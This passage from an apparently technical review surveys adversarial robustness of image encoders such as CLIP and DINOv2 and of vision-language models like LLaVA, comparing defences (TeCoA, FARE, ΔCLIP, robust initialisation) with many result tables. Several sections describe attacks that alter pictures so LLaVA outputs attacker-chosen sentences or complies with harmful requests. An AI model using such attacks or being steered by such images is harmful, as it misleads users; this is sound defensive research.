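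Two other studies of DINOv2 had similar results. In *Beyond Classification* (2025), the small version withstood blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, but plain PGD ruined its performance on every measure. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well encoders could spot abnormal pictures after seeing only four normal examples. The smallest encoder did best, and its lead over the base and large versions widened under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The paper's explanation is that larger encoders turn small changes in the picture into larger changes in the vector. That may be right, but the smallest encoder was already the best on clean pictures, so this result is a poor basis for a general rule.

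There is less evidence on the effect of training data. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) connected the same 7-billion-weight language model to four image encoders. Under weaker attacks, the version with SigLIP, which learns from web captions as CLIP does, scored slightly higher than the one with CLIP. Both did clearly better than the versions with DINOv2 or an ImageNet encoder. Under FGSM, for example, the SigLIP version correctly answered 60.6% of the questions about photographs in the VQAv2 test, compared with 46.2% for the DINOv2 version. The paper suggests this is because CLIP and SigLIP were trained on a wider range of pictures.

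On TextVQA, where the answer depends on reading text in the picture, the scores under the same attack were 24.4% and 8.0%. Training without captions does little to teach an encoder to read, so part of these gaps probably exists without any attack. The four encoders differ in both training method and data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A one-step attack is also weak evidence of how much accuracy would remain under a stronger one.

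In these tests, neither a larger encoder nor a different training corpus gave an undefended encoder useful robustness at budgets of 2/255 or more. This matches the results for classifiers trained on labelled images, where size helped at 0.5/255 and 1/255 but made almost no difference at 2/255.

### From the encoder to the language model

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models of this kind, each connect CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder to a language model. Their developers trained the connecting part and left CLIP's weights unchanged. The language model receives only the encoder's output, not the pixels, so if an attack makes the encoder give a picture of a plane a vector typical of deer, the language model can't correct the error by checking the picture.

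The whole path from pixels to output words is differentiable, so an attacker can run PGD on the full model without having to attack the encoder separately. PGD can raise the loss on the right answer or lower the loss on a sentence the attacker chooses. Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, call CLIP a "single point of failure" for the models built on it.

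Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks at 4/255 cut LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 from 74.5% to 0.0%. Its CIDEr score on COCO photographs fell from 115.5 to 3.1. CIDEr measures how well captions agree with those written by people, and scores can exceed 100. They also tried to make LLaVA produce one of six fixed sentences, such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." All 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255, a change they consider completely imperceptible.

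Schlarmann and colleagues' transfer test shows that much of the weakness is in the shared encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same CLIP encoder but different language models and connecting parts. Images altered to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions cut LLaVA's score to 25.5, and images altered to spoil LLaVA's captions cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. When the researchers replaced the target model's CLIP with an adversarially fine-tuned version, the same images did hardly any damage.

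### Fine-tuning with class sentences

Adversarial fine-tuning starts from the finished encoder and trains it on attacked pictures for a short time, which is far cheaper than adversarial training from the start. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022), Mao, Geng and colleagues found that the choice of loss decides whether this works for CLIP. The ordinary recipe made the encoder somewhat harder to attack, but it destroyed most of the zero-shot ability. Their own method, text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA, keeps the text encoder in the loss:

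minimise over φ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed z of −log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) ) ]

Here z is an altered version of the picture x, and y is its correct class. This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, with ImageNet's class sentences in place of a trained classification layer. The text encoder stays fixed, so training keeps the vector for an attacked picture of a dog close to the existing vector for "dog", which keeps the image vectors compatible with other sentences too.

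Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompting, which leaves the encoder's weights alone and learns an addition to its input. These are their averages for CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.56% | 6.57% |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 18.49% | 10.62% |
| TeCoA with visual prompting | 53.00% | 32.00% |
| TeCoA with fine-tuning | 55.97% | 38.18% |

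TeCoA with fine-tuning raises robust accuracy by 31.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 8.6 points. Fine-tuning works better than prompting when the loss includes text, and worse when it does not.

Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with TeCoA. Its loss uses only the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so it doesn't prevent the encoder from distorting the vectors of images from other classes. The loss also compares vectors by cosine, which ignores their length, so fine-tuning can change the length of each image vector. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the vectors without normalizing them, and the layers connecting the encoder to their language models were trained on vectors with the original lengths.

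Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 with TeCoA at 4/255 left clean ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.2%, but accuracy on a dataset of car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that adversarial fine-tuning can also overfit, and used the original pretrained model as a guide during fine-tuning to limit this.

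### Keeping attacked vectors near the original ones

Schlarmann and colleagues dropped both the labels and the sentences. Their method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and trains the new one to give attacked pictures the vectors that the old one gave to the clean pictures:

L(φ, x) = the maximum over allowed z of ‖ φ(z) − φ_orig(x) ‖²

A loss of zero would mean that the new encoder exactly reproduces the old vectors, including their lengths, for any attack within the budget. The developers of LLaVA could then switch to the new encoder without retraining the rest of the model.

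Small distances between vectors also keep zero-shot classification intact. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that for any sentence t:

| cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_orig(x), ψ(t)) | ≤ (2/ℓ) · ‖ φ(x) − φ_orig(x) ‖

Here ℓ is the length of the longer of the two image vectors. If ℓ is 10 and the vectors are 0.5 apart, no cosine can change by more than 0.1, so a class that leads by more than 0.2 keeps its lead. The inequality holds for any two image vectors, including those of a clean picture and its attacked version. Applying it to a picture attacked with PGD doesn't certify robustness, because PGD only approximately maximizes the loss and a stronger attack may move the vector further.

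Fine-tuning went through ImageNet twice, using a ten-step attack. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP, which went through 400 million images 32 times. Their estimate is consistent with the number of passes through the model, since 2.6 million images at 11 passes each make about 28 million, compared with 12.8 billion for the original training.

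They compared FARE with TeCoA on ViT-L/14 at two training budgets:

| Encoder | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
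| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On the 13 datasets other than ImageNet, FARE's clean accuracy drops about seven points less than TeCoA's at either training budget. TeCoA is far more robust on ImageNet, as expected, since it trains on ImageNet's labels.

FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes from PCAM, one of the 13 datasets, and isn't evidence that FARE is more robust. PCAM has two classes, and every encoder in the table scores about 50% on its clean pictures, which is chance. Under attack, FARE trained at 4/255 still scores about 50%, while TeCoA scores 44%. Without PCAM, the two averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. At 2/255, FARE leads by nearly four points even without PCAM, so its advantage there is real.

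Accuracy also differs greatly between the datasets in these averages. At 4/255, the FARE encoder trained at that budget gets 74.4% right on STL-10, which has ten classes that are easy to tell apart, but only 12.7% on car models and 2.6% on aircraft models. Accuracy falls first on tasks that require fine distinctions. On car models, it drops from 63.8% on clean images to 30.0% at 2/255.

Because FARE preserves the vectors, it works better than TeCoA inside LLaVA. With encoders trained at 4/255, LLaVA's COCO score on clean images is 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA. Under attack at 4/255, the scores are 40.9 and 35.3. With either encoder, all 150 attempts to force LLaVA to output a fixed sentence at 4/255 failed. With encoders trained at 2/255, three attempts succeeded against FARE and five against TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 attack steps for this test because attacks with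 500 steps were much less successful and would have made every encoder look safer.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, pictures altered to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At a perturbation size of 16/255, LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder gave 24 harmful answers out of 40, up from 12 with clean pictures. With the fine-tuned encoders it gave 14 or 15, close to the number for clean pictures. At 64/255 it gave 23 with either fine-tuned encoder. They call this test preliminary because better jailbreak attacks may follow.

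FARE doesn't use a text encoder, so it also works on encoders trained without one. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied it to DINO, DINOv2 and several CLIP models. After fine-tuning, the models' ratings of how similar two images are matched people's more closely. FARE and TeCoA protect only the image encoder, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs its own adversarial fine-tuning.

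### Training CLIP on attacked pictures from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that two passes through ImageNet are too little training on too narrow a dataset. They trained an image encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch on adversarially perturbed web images, using the same kind of objective as AdvXL and a frozen text encoder pretrained on clean data.

The pictures come from DataComp-1B, with half of the captions taken from the web and half written by a model. Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained the encoder to support writing captions, because this helped both clean and robust accuracy in early tests. Training had three stages:

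| Picture size | Attack steps | Budget | Pictures seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

ΔCLIP is a ViT-H/14, about twice the size of the ViT-L/14 that FARE and TeCoA started from, and took about a week to train on 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Its training processed more than 2,000 times as many images as FARE's fine-tuning. But because most of those images were small, training its image encoder took roughly as much compute as OpenAI's ordinary training of ViT-L/14, as estimated from the number of image patches and passes through the network.

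Wang, Xie and colleagues tested all the encoders on 1,000 random pictures per dataset at 4/255, with two AutoAttack-style attacks of 100 steps each. OpenAI's CLIP scored zero on every dataset. In the table, each cell for a defended encoder gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second, and the training budget for TeCoA and FARE is 4/255:

| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP, clean | TeCoA | FARE | ΔCLIP |
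|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.9% / 42.5% | 70.8% / 35.4% | 74.8% / 60.0% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sketches) | 89.1% | 74.4% / 41.9% | 80.2% / 40.7% | 91.3% / 81.5% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 77.5% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 46.1% / 21.6% |
| Car models | 79.4% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 91.7% / 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 78.4% / 29.7% | 76.3% / 27.2% | 95.1% / 68.0% |
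| Flowers | 78.2% | 38.4% / 12.4% | 58.0% / 12.2% | 77.0% / 66.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 61.4% | 22.5% / 6.5% | 18.2% / 11.1% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

ΔCLIP reaches 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, 17.5 points above the best fine-tuned encoder. The best earlier classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels reached a similar 59.6%, although the test pictures and attacks differ. ΔCLIP's gains over the fine-tuned encoders are largest on datasets whose classes are far from ImageNet's, such as car models, where robust accuracy rises from 12.7% to 88.0%. This supports the suspicion that the fine-tuned encoders had overfitted to ImageNet.

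The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining. ΔCLIP is also larger, takes larger input images, was trained on a different corpus, and finished training at 8/255 instead of 4/255. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap.

The loss in ΔCLIP's clean accuracy is also hard to estimate, because Wang, Xie and colleagues compare it with OpenAI's smaller encoder, not with an undefended ViT-H/14 trained on the same images. That undefended model would probably beat OpenAI's, so the true loss is likely larger than the 1.8-point drop measured on ImageNet. The drop on ImageNet-A may come mostly from the training data, since OpenCLIP, an undefended CLIP trained on another public corpus, scores only 46.5% there. That explanation doesn't work for the drop on EuroSAT, where OpenCLIP scores 62.3%.

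Wang, Xie and colleagues then built LLaVA models on ΔCLIP. In one version, they also trained the language model on attacked pictures, with an attacker who alters each picture to make the model predict the wrong next word of the answer. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and accuracy on VQAv2:

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
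|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, language model also trained on attacks at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Replacing the encoder accounts for most of the gain. The extra training at 8/255 raises the VQAv2 score by 11.3 points under attacks of that size but lowers it by 5.3 points on clean images. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the same training with an ordinary CLIP encoder, the model collapsed completely, so a language model can't easily learn to compensate for a fragile encoder.

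At 16/255, attempts to force a fixed sentence succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with the last model in the table. TeCoA's figure overstates its robustness, because any answer without the target sentence counts as a successful defence, and LLaVA with TeCoA often writes captions that have little to do with the picture. The pictures altered to attack the most robust models seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing. Gaziv and colleagues had similarly found that attacks on robust classifiers produced features that people could recognise.

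### More computation when the model answers

All of these repairs add compute during training. A model can also use more compute when it answers, for example by reasoning in writing first. Longer reasoning made OpenAI's models more robust to text attacks, but it helped much less with pictures. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures altered at 16/255 to fool Google's Bard, the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o1-v fell from 46% to 39% at the longest reasoning tested.

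McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that reasoning about an attacked picture helps only if the model can make sense of it. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It predicts that extra compute at inference helps more when the model has seen something like the attacked pictures in training.

They first asked several models to classify the Attack-Bard pictures, either at once or after up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The small LLaVA models chose among 30 answers and the two large models among 1,000:

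| Model | Encoder | Clean, without → with reasoning | Attacked, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FARE, trained at 2/255 | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, trained on attacks | ΔCLIP | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | No adversarial training | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | No adversarial training | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

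On attacked pictures, the gain from reasoning was statistically significant only for the two models with robust encoders. But the small models gained 6.5 points with the ordinary encoder, 9.5 with FARE and 11.0 with ΔCLIP, or 13, 19 and 22 pictures. The six-picture difference between the first two is weak evidence that the model with FARE benefits more from reasoning. The pattern is clearer as a share of the errors on attacked pictures, of which reasoning removed about 10% with the ordinary encoder, 22% with FARE and 29% with ΔCLIP. The results for the two large models show that a language model with 72 or 90 billion weights doesn't make up for an undefended encoder.

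In a second experiment the attacker had full access to the model and tried to make it give a false answer about the colour, shape or texture of an object. The prompt told the model to trust a written description over the picture if the two conflicted. McDonald and colleagues increased compute by repeating that description, and counted how many PGD steps the attacker needed, up to 100. At 64/255, going from no description to five copies raised the average from 6.2 to 7.4 steps with the ordinary encoder, from 6.7 to 9.2 with FARE and from 25.4 to 63.2 with ΔCLIP.

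FARE was trained at only 2/255, so a budget of 64/255 took the pictures far outside its training. At 16/255, the same change raised its average from 18.8 to 27.2 steps, while the ordinary encoder still gained little, from 5.7 to 7.0. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but with 12 cases per average, the FARE figures have standard errors of about seven steps. Against the ΔCLIP model, no attack at 16/255 succeeded within 100 steps. Longer attacks might still succeed, since Schlarmann and colleagues needed thousands of steps to measure the true success rate of targeted attacks on LLaVA.

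The third test comes closest to how people use current models. McDonald and colleagues used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a vision-language model trained to reason at length, and compared the original with a version whose image encoder they had fine-tuned with FARE. Both versions reasoned for up to thousands of tokens about each Attack-Bard picture, but longer reasoning brought significant gains only with the fine-tuned encoder. On an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the fine-tuned version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

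In the ICLR 2026 version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald and colleagues advise combining defences during training with extra compute at inference. Most of their models are small, and the most robust one comes from a team that overlaps with theirs. They leave to future work whether the pattern holds for the largest models after adversarial training or fine-tuning.

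## Whether more pretraining images help after adversarial fine-tuning

The adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders were pretrained in the standard way on 400 million web images and trained on adversarial images only in a short final stage. Developers like this order because standard pretraining takes far less compute per image than adversarial pretraining. Does standard pretraining on a larger corpus raise a network's robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning?

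More pretraining images could either help or hurt robustness after adversarial fine-tuning. They usually teach a network better features, which raise its clean accuracy and so leave more correct answers to defend. But standard training also teaches networks to use faint patterns that an attacker can erase, such as the image components with 2% of the variation in Prach and Lampert's experiment, and more images may teach more of these patterns. Among the undefended networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested, more pretraining images made ResNets more robust and ViT-B/16 less robust.

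A controlled test would change only the pretraining dataset and hold fixed the architecture, the pretraining objective, the number of images processed in pretraining and the adversarial fine-tuning recipe. It would report clean and robust accuracy separately and repeat each run to measure chance variation. Nobody seems to have published exactly this test, and the nearest experiments all change something else or mix the two kinds of accuracy.

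### Pretraining on attacked ImageNet pictures

The best-known result in favour of pretraining doesn't answer the question, because the pretraining was itself adversarial. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on attacked versions of them. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five epochs with a ten-step attack at 8/255. They tested with a 20-step PGD attack:

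| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Change, in points | −0.2 | +11.6 | +0.1 | +9.2 |

Clean accuracy barely changed, and robust accuracy rose by about ten points. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD, RobustBench lists the pretrained networks at 54.92% on CIFAR-10 and 28.42% on CIFAR-100, which is 2.5 and 5.1 points lower than under PGD.

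The baseline on CIFAR-10 was also weak. Its two scores exactly match those of the wide network of Mądry and colleagues, so they were probably copied from that paper. Adversarial pretraining scored about four points higher under AutoAttack than the 50.80% that Gowal and colleagues reached with the same network and no extra images. When they added half a million CIFAR-like web photographs, that network reached 58.41%. Photographs close to the task therefore seem to have helped more than a larger set of general ones, though the two methods also differ in how long the network trained on CIFAR-10.

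Hendrycks and colleagues tried pretraining without adversarial examples and report that it "does not provide substantial robustness", but they give no figures. They fine-tuned for only five epochs on CIFAR-10, or 250,000 images counting repeats, so a normally pretrained network had little time to become robust.

They also removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, many of them dogs, birds and cats, and repeated the experiment with a smaller WideResNet-40-2. Robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points, so the network didn't depend on having seen the same animals before. When they froze the pretrained WideResNet-28-10 and adversarially trained only its last layer, it still reached 46.6% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, slightly above the old baseline.

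### Can a larger ordinary corpus replace adversarial pretraining?

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* with three versions of ViT-B/16. One had standard training on ImageNet-1K, one was a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-2B (about two billion captioned web images), and one had adversarial training on ImageNet-1K at 4/255. They adversarially fine-tuned each on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, using a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255. They did the same with Swin-B, but had no CLIP version.

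The table gives the scores after fine-tuning all the weights from the standard ImageNet-1K starting point, then the differences from those scores, in percentage points, for the other two starting points. Robust accuracy is measured under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network and dataset | Standard start: clean | Robust | CLIP start: clean | Robust | Adversarial start: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
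| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 50.5% | −9.4 | −5.2 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| ViT-B/16, Caltech256 | 52.8% | 25.9% | −15.7 | −20.6 | +18.2 | +10.8 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% | 51.8% | – | – | +5.5 | +7.3 |
| Swin-B, Caltech256 | 62.7% | 34.8% | – | – | +14.6 | +14.4 |

Starting from CLIP gave worse results than starting from the adversarially trained model on both datasets and both kinds of accuracy, although CLIP's training corpus was more than a thousand times larger. Hua and colleagues conclude that a smaller robust model is a better starting point than a larger non-robust one.

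The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus, because the training objective changed too. The CLIP encoder learned to match pictures with captions, while the ImageNet network learned to name classes. Some of the CLIP runs also appear to have failed. When Hua and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to them, the CLIP network scored 4.86% on Caltech256 both with and without an attack. A network that gives the same answer for every picture would produce that result, and Mądry and colleagues saw this behavior in small MNIST networks.

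The learning rate may have been too high for CLIP. Hua and colleagues tried four rates when fine-tuning all the weights, and in later experiments with a better-prepared network, the best rate was often the lowest of those four or even lower. The TeCoA encoders show that adversarial fine-tuning can work on CLIP.

### How a non-robust start wastes the pretraining

If an ordinary encoder stays frozen, a new last layer receives only the encoder's output vectors, with no information about which ones an attack has moved. When Hua and colleagues adversarially trained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 0.2% with the standard ViT-B/16 encoder, 0.0% with the CLIP encoder and 35.8% with the adversarially pretrained encoder.

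Fine-tuning all the weights can make a standard encoder robust, but the network must then learn robust features to replace its fragile ones from the fine-tuning images alone. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images may be enough for this, but it is much harder with Caltech256's 14,649 training images, where the standard ViT-B/16 reached only 25.9% robust accuracy.

A robust encoder can lose its robustness during fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned the adversarially pretrained Swin-B on Caltech256 without any attacks. When they trained only the last layer, robust accuracy was 47.1%, and adversarial fine-tuning of that layer raised it to 54.5%. When they trained all the weights, robust accuracy was 0.2%, and adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 49.1%. In the second case, nearly all the final robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning, so most of the compute used for adversarial pretraining was wasted.

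### Training the last layer first

A new last layer starts with random weights, and its early mistakes send large, unhelpful corrections back into the encoder. Hua and colleagues therefore proposed robust linear initialisation, or RoLI, which has two steps:

1. Freeze the adversarially pretrained encoder and train only the new last layer on attacked pictures.
2. Starting from that layer, continue adversarial training with all the weights, or with a chosen subset of them.

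The second step can use a lower learning rate, because the last layer already works. On the five datasets they tested, the best rate for fine-tuning all the weights was five to ten times lower than with a random last layer. These are the results for Swin-B, with robust accuracy again under ten-step PGD at 8/255:

| Dataset | Random last layer: clean | Robust | RoLI: clean | Robust | Gain in clean accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
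|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 59.1% | 94.2% | 60.9% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 35.6% | 76.3% | 37.4% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Caltech256 | 77.4% | 49.1% | 83.8% | 55.4% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 70.8% | 31.6% | 74.3% | 32.0% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.9% | 24.8% | 91.6% | 45.6% | 25.7 | 20.8 |

RoLI's average gain is 7.7 points of clean accuracy and 6.2 of robust accuracy, but two thirds of the robust gain comes from Stanford Dogs. That dataset's images come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had probably seen many of them. The second step also did almost nothing there, as training the last layer alone gave 91.6% clean and 45.5% robust accuracy. Without Stanford Dogs, the average gains are 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 of robust accuracy.

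Inherited robustness is also limited to roughly the pretraining budget of 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, the network with only its last layer trained scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255 but 30.9% at 8/255. Combining RoLI with LoRA gave 74.3% at 4/255 and 38.4% at 8/255.

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, tested whether fine-tuning from a robust start needs a strong attack by replacing seven-step PGD with FGSM. Unlike many networks trained on FGSM from scratch, the adversarially pretrained Swin-B kept its resistance to PGD at 4/255 and 8/255. Its robust accuracy was on average 0.39 and 1.39 points lower than with PGD fine-tuning, and training took about a quarter of the time. With RoLI, using PGD instead of FGSM in both steps added only 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 at 8/255, but training took 4.2 times as long.

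So a robust start makes fine-tuning work better and take less compute. Zhao and Bagchi used only robust starts for these tests, so their results don't show whether FGSM is enough for an ordinary network pretrained on a larger corpus. RoLI doesn't help with that case either, because its first step needs an encoder that is already robust.

### The same architecture with different corpora

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) comes closest to the clean test. It compared 40 pretrained networks of 5 to 90 million weights, fine-tuning each on six small datasets, such as flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures, with 1,020 to 6,922 training images per dataset. Training used ten-step PGD attacks at 4/255 and either the TRADES loss or the plain adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues.

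The paper measures each network's accuracy on each dataset in five ways: on clean images, under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur. It ranks the combinations by adding up their positions in the resulting 30 comparisons, and separately reports the sum of the 30 accuracies. Dividing that sum by 30 gives an average accuracy, which can be used to compare corpora within one architecture. The paper refers to ImageNet-21K as ImageNet-22K, and the LAION-2B networks are CLIP encoders.

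| Network | Loss | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | TRADES | 54.7% | 66.0% | 64.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Plain | 48.0% | 53.3% | 51.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | TRADES | 52.0% | 50.2% | – |
| ConvNeXt-T | Plain | 47.3% | 43.7% | – |
| ViT-B/16 | TRADES | 41.7% | 30.7% | 42.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Plain | 37.7% | 29.1% | 28.5% |
| ViT-S/16 | TRADES | 30.5% | 27.5% | – |
| ViT-S/16 | Plain | 9.1% | 21.6% | – |

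Pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K helped in three of the eight rows and hurt in five, with an average change of 0.1 points. The largest gain that looks trustworthy is 11.2 points for ConvNeXt-B with TRADES, which became the best of all 80 combinations of network and loss. The 12.5-point gain for ViT-S/16 probably reflects a failed training run for the ImageNet-1K version, whose average of 9.1% is very low.

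ViT-B/16 lost 11.0 points with TRADES and 8.5 with the plain loss. This resembles the drop Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured without a defence. The two results may share a cause, but ConvNeXt-T also lost points here, so the explanation can't simply be that transformers respond differently to data.

ConvNeXt-B scored about the same whether it was pretrained on LAION-2B or ImageNet-21K, although LAION-2B has more than a hundred times as many images. Labels may help more per image than captions, or both datasets may already be large enough for a network of this size. This comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

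Two of the ConvNeXt-B networks come much closer to differing only in their pretraining corpus. Both are CLIP encoders, one trained on LAION-2B and the other on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset chosen for visual appeal. Their names indicate that both processed about 13 billion images in pretraining, counting repeats. After fine-tuning, the network trained on the larger corpus was 3.9 points ahead with TRADES (64.7% against 60.8%) and 3.0 points ahead with the plain loss (51.4% against 48.4%). This is modest evidence that more images help, but the filter also changed the kind of picture, and a set chosen for visual appeal may lack the ordinary photographs that matter for aircraft or satellite pictures.

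These averages don't separate clean from robust accuracy. If a network gained ten points on both clean and corrupted images and nothing under attack, its average would rise by only four. For ConvNeXt-B to gain 11.2 points without any gain under attack, its clean and corrupted scores would both have had to rise by about 28, so its robust accuracy almost certainly rose too. The LAION pair's gain could be mostly in clean accuracy.

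Several details of the method make small differences unreliable:

- Each test image seems to have faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, in rotation, instead of all four. That makes the test weaker than the usual AutoAttack and the scores higher.
- Every combination had the same 140 minutes of computing to find its learning rates and other settings, so larger networks had fewer tries.
- The test sets have 1,000 images or fewer, and the paper gives no spread between repeated runs of a combination.

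Tuning each network separately is fairer than giving them all the same settings, but it means the recipe was not exactly the same for each corpus.

### What longer fine-tuning does to the starting point

Fine-tuning moves the weights step by step towards whatever lowers the loss on the new dataset. After a few steps, the network is still close to its starting point. After very many steps on a large dataset, networks with different starting points may reach nearly the same accuracy. In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues found this in ordinary training, where object detectors trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones if they trained long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their paper partly in reply, and argued that robustness was an exception.

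Hua and colleagues' results fit the idea that longer fine-tuning reduces the advantage of starting from adversarially pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs, or a million images, and the adversarially pretrained ViT-B/16 had 1.2 points higher robust accuracy than the standard one. On Caltech256, it ran for 40 epochs, or about 590,000 images, and the lead was 10.8 points. For Swin-B, the leads were 7.3 and 14.4 points, respectively. The datasets also differ in their number of classes and in how closely their images resemble ImageNet's, so training length is only one possible reason for the larger leads on Caltech256.

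*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared fine-tuning for 5 and 50 epochs. It reports that starting from adversarially pretrained weights wins when fine-tuning is short. The four highest-ranked combinations after 5 epochs all started from such weights, but they cover only two architectures, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50. Ten pairs of results compare adversarial and standard ImageNet-1K pretraining with the same architecture and loss. By rank, adversarial pretraining was better in eight pairs after 5 epochs and in five after 50. By average accuracy, it was better in four and then five, so its advantage faded with longer fine-tuning only when measured by rank.

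A larger ordinary corpus followed a different pattern. These are the average accuracies for ConvNeXt-B with TRADES:

| Pretraining | 5 epochs | 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, standard | 21.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet-1K, adversarial | 11.2% | 55.4% |
| ImageNet-21K, standard | 19.3% | 66.0% |
| LAION-Aesthetics, CLIP | 18.6% | 60.8% |
| LAION-2B, CLIP | 15.4% | 64.7% |

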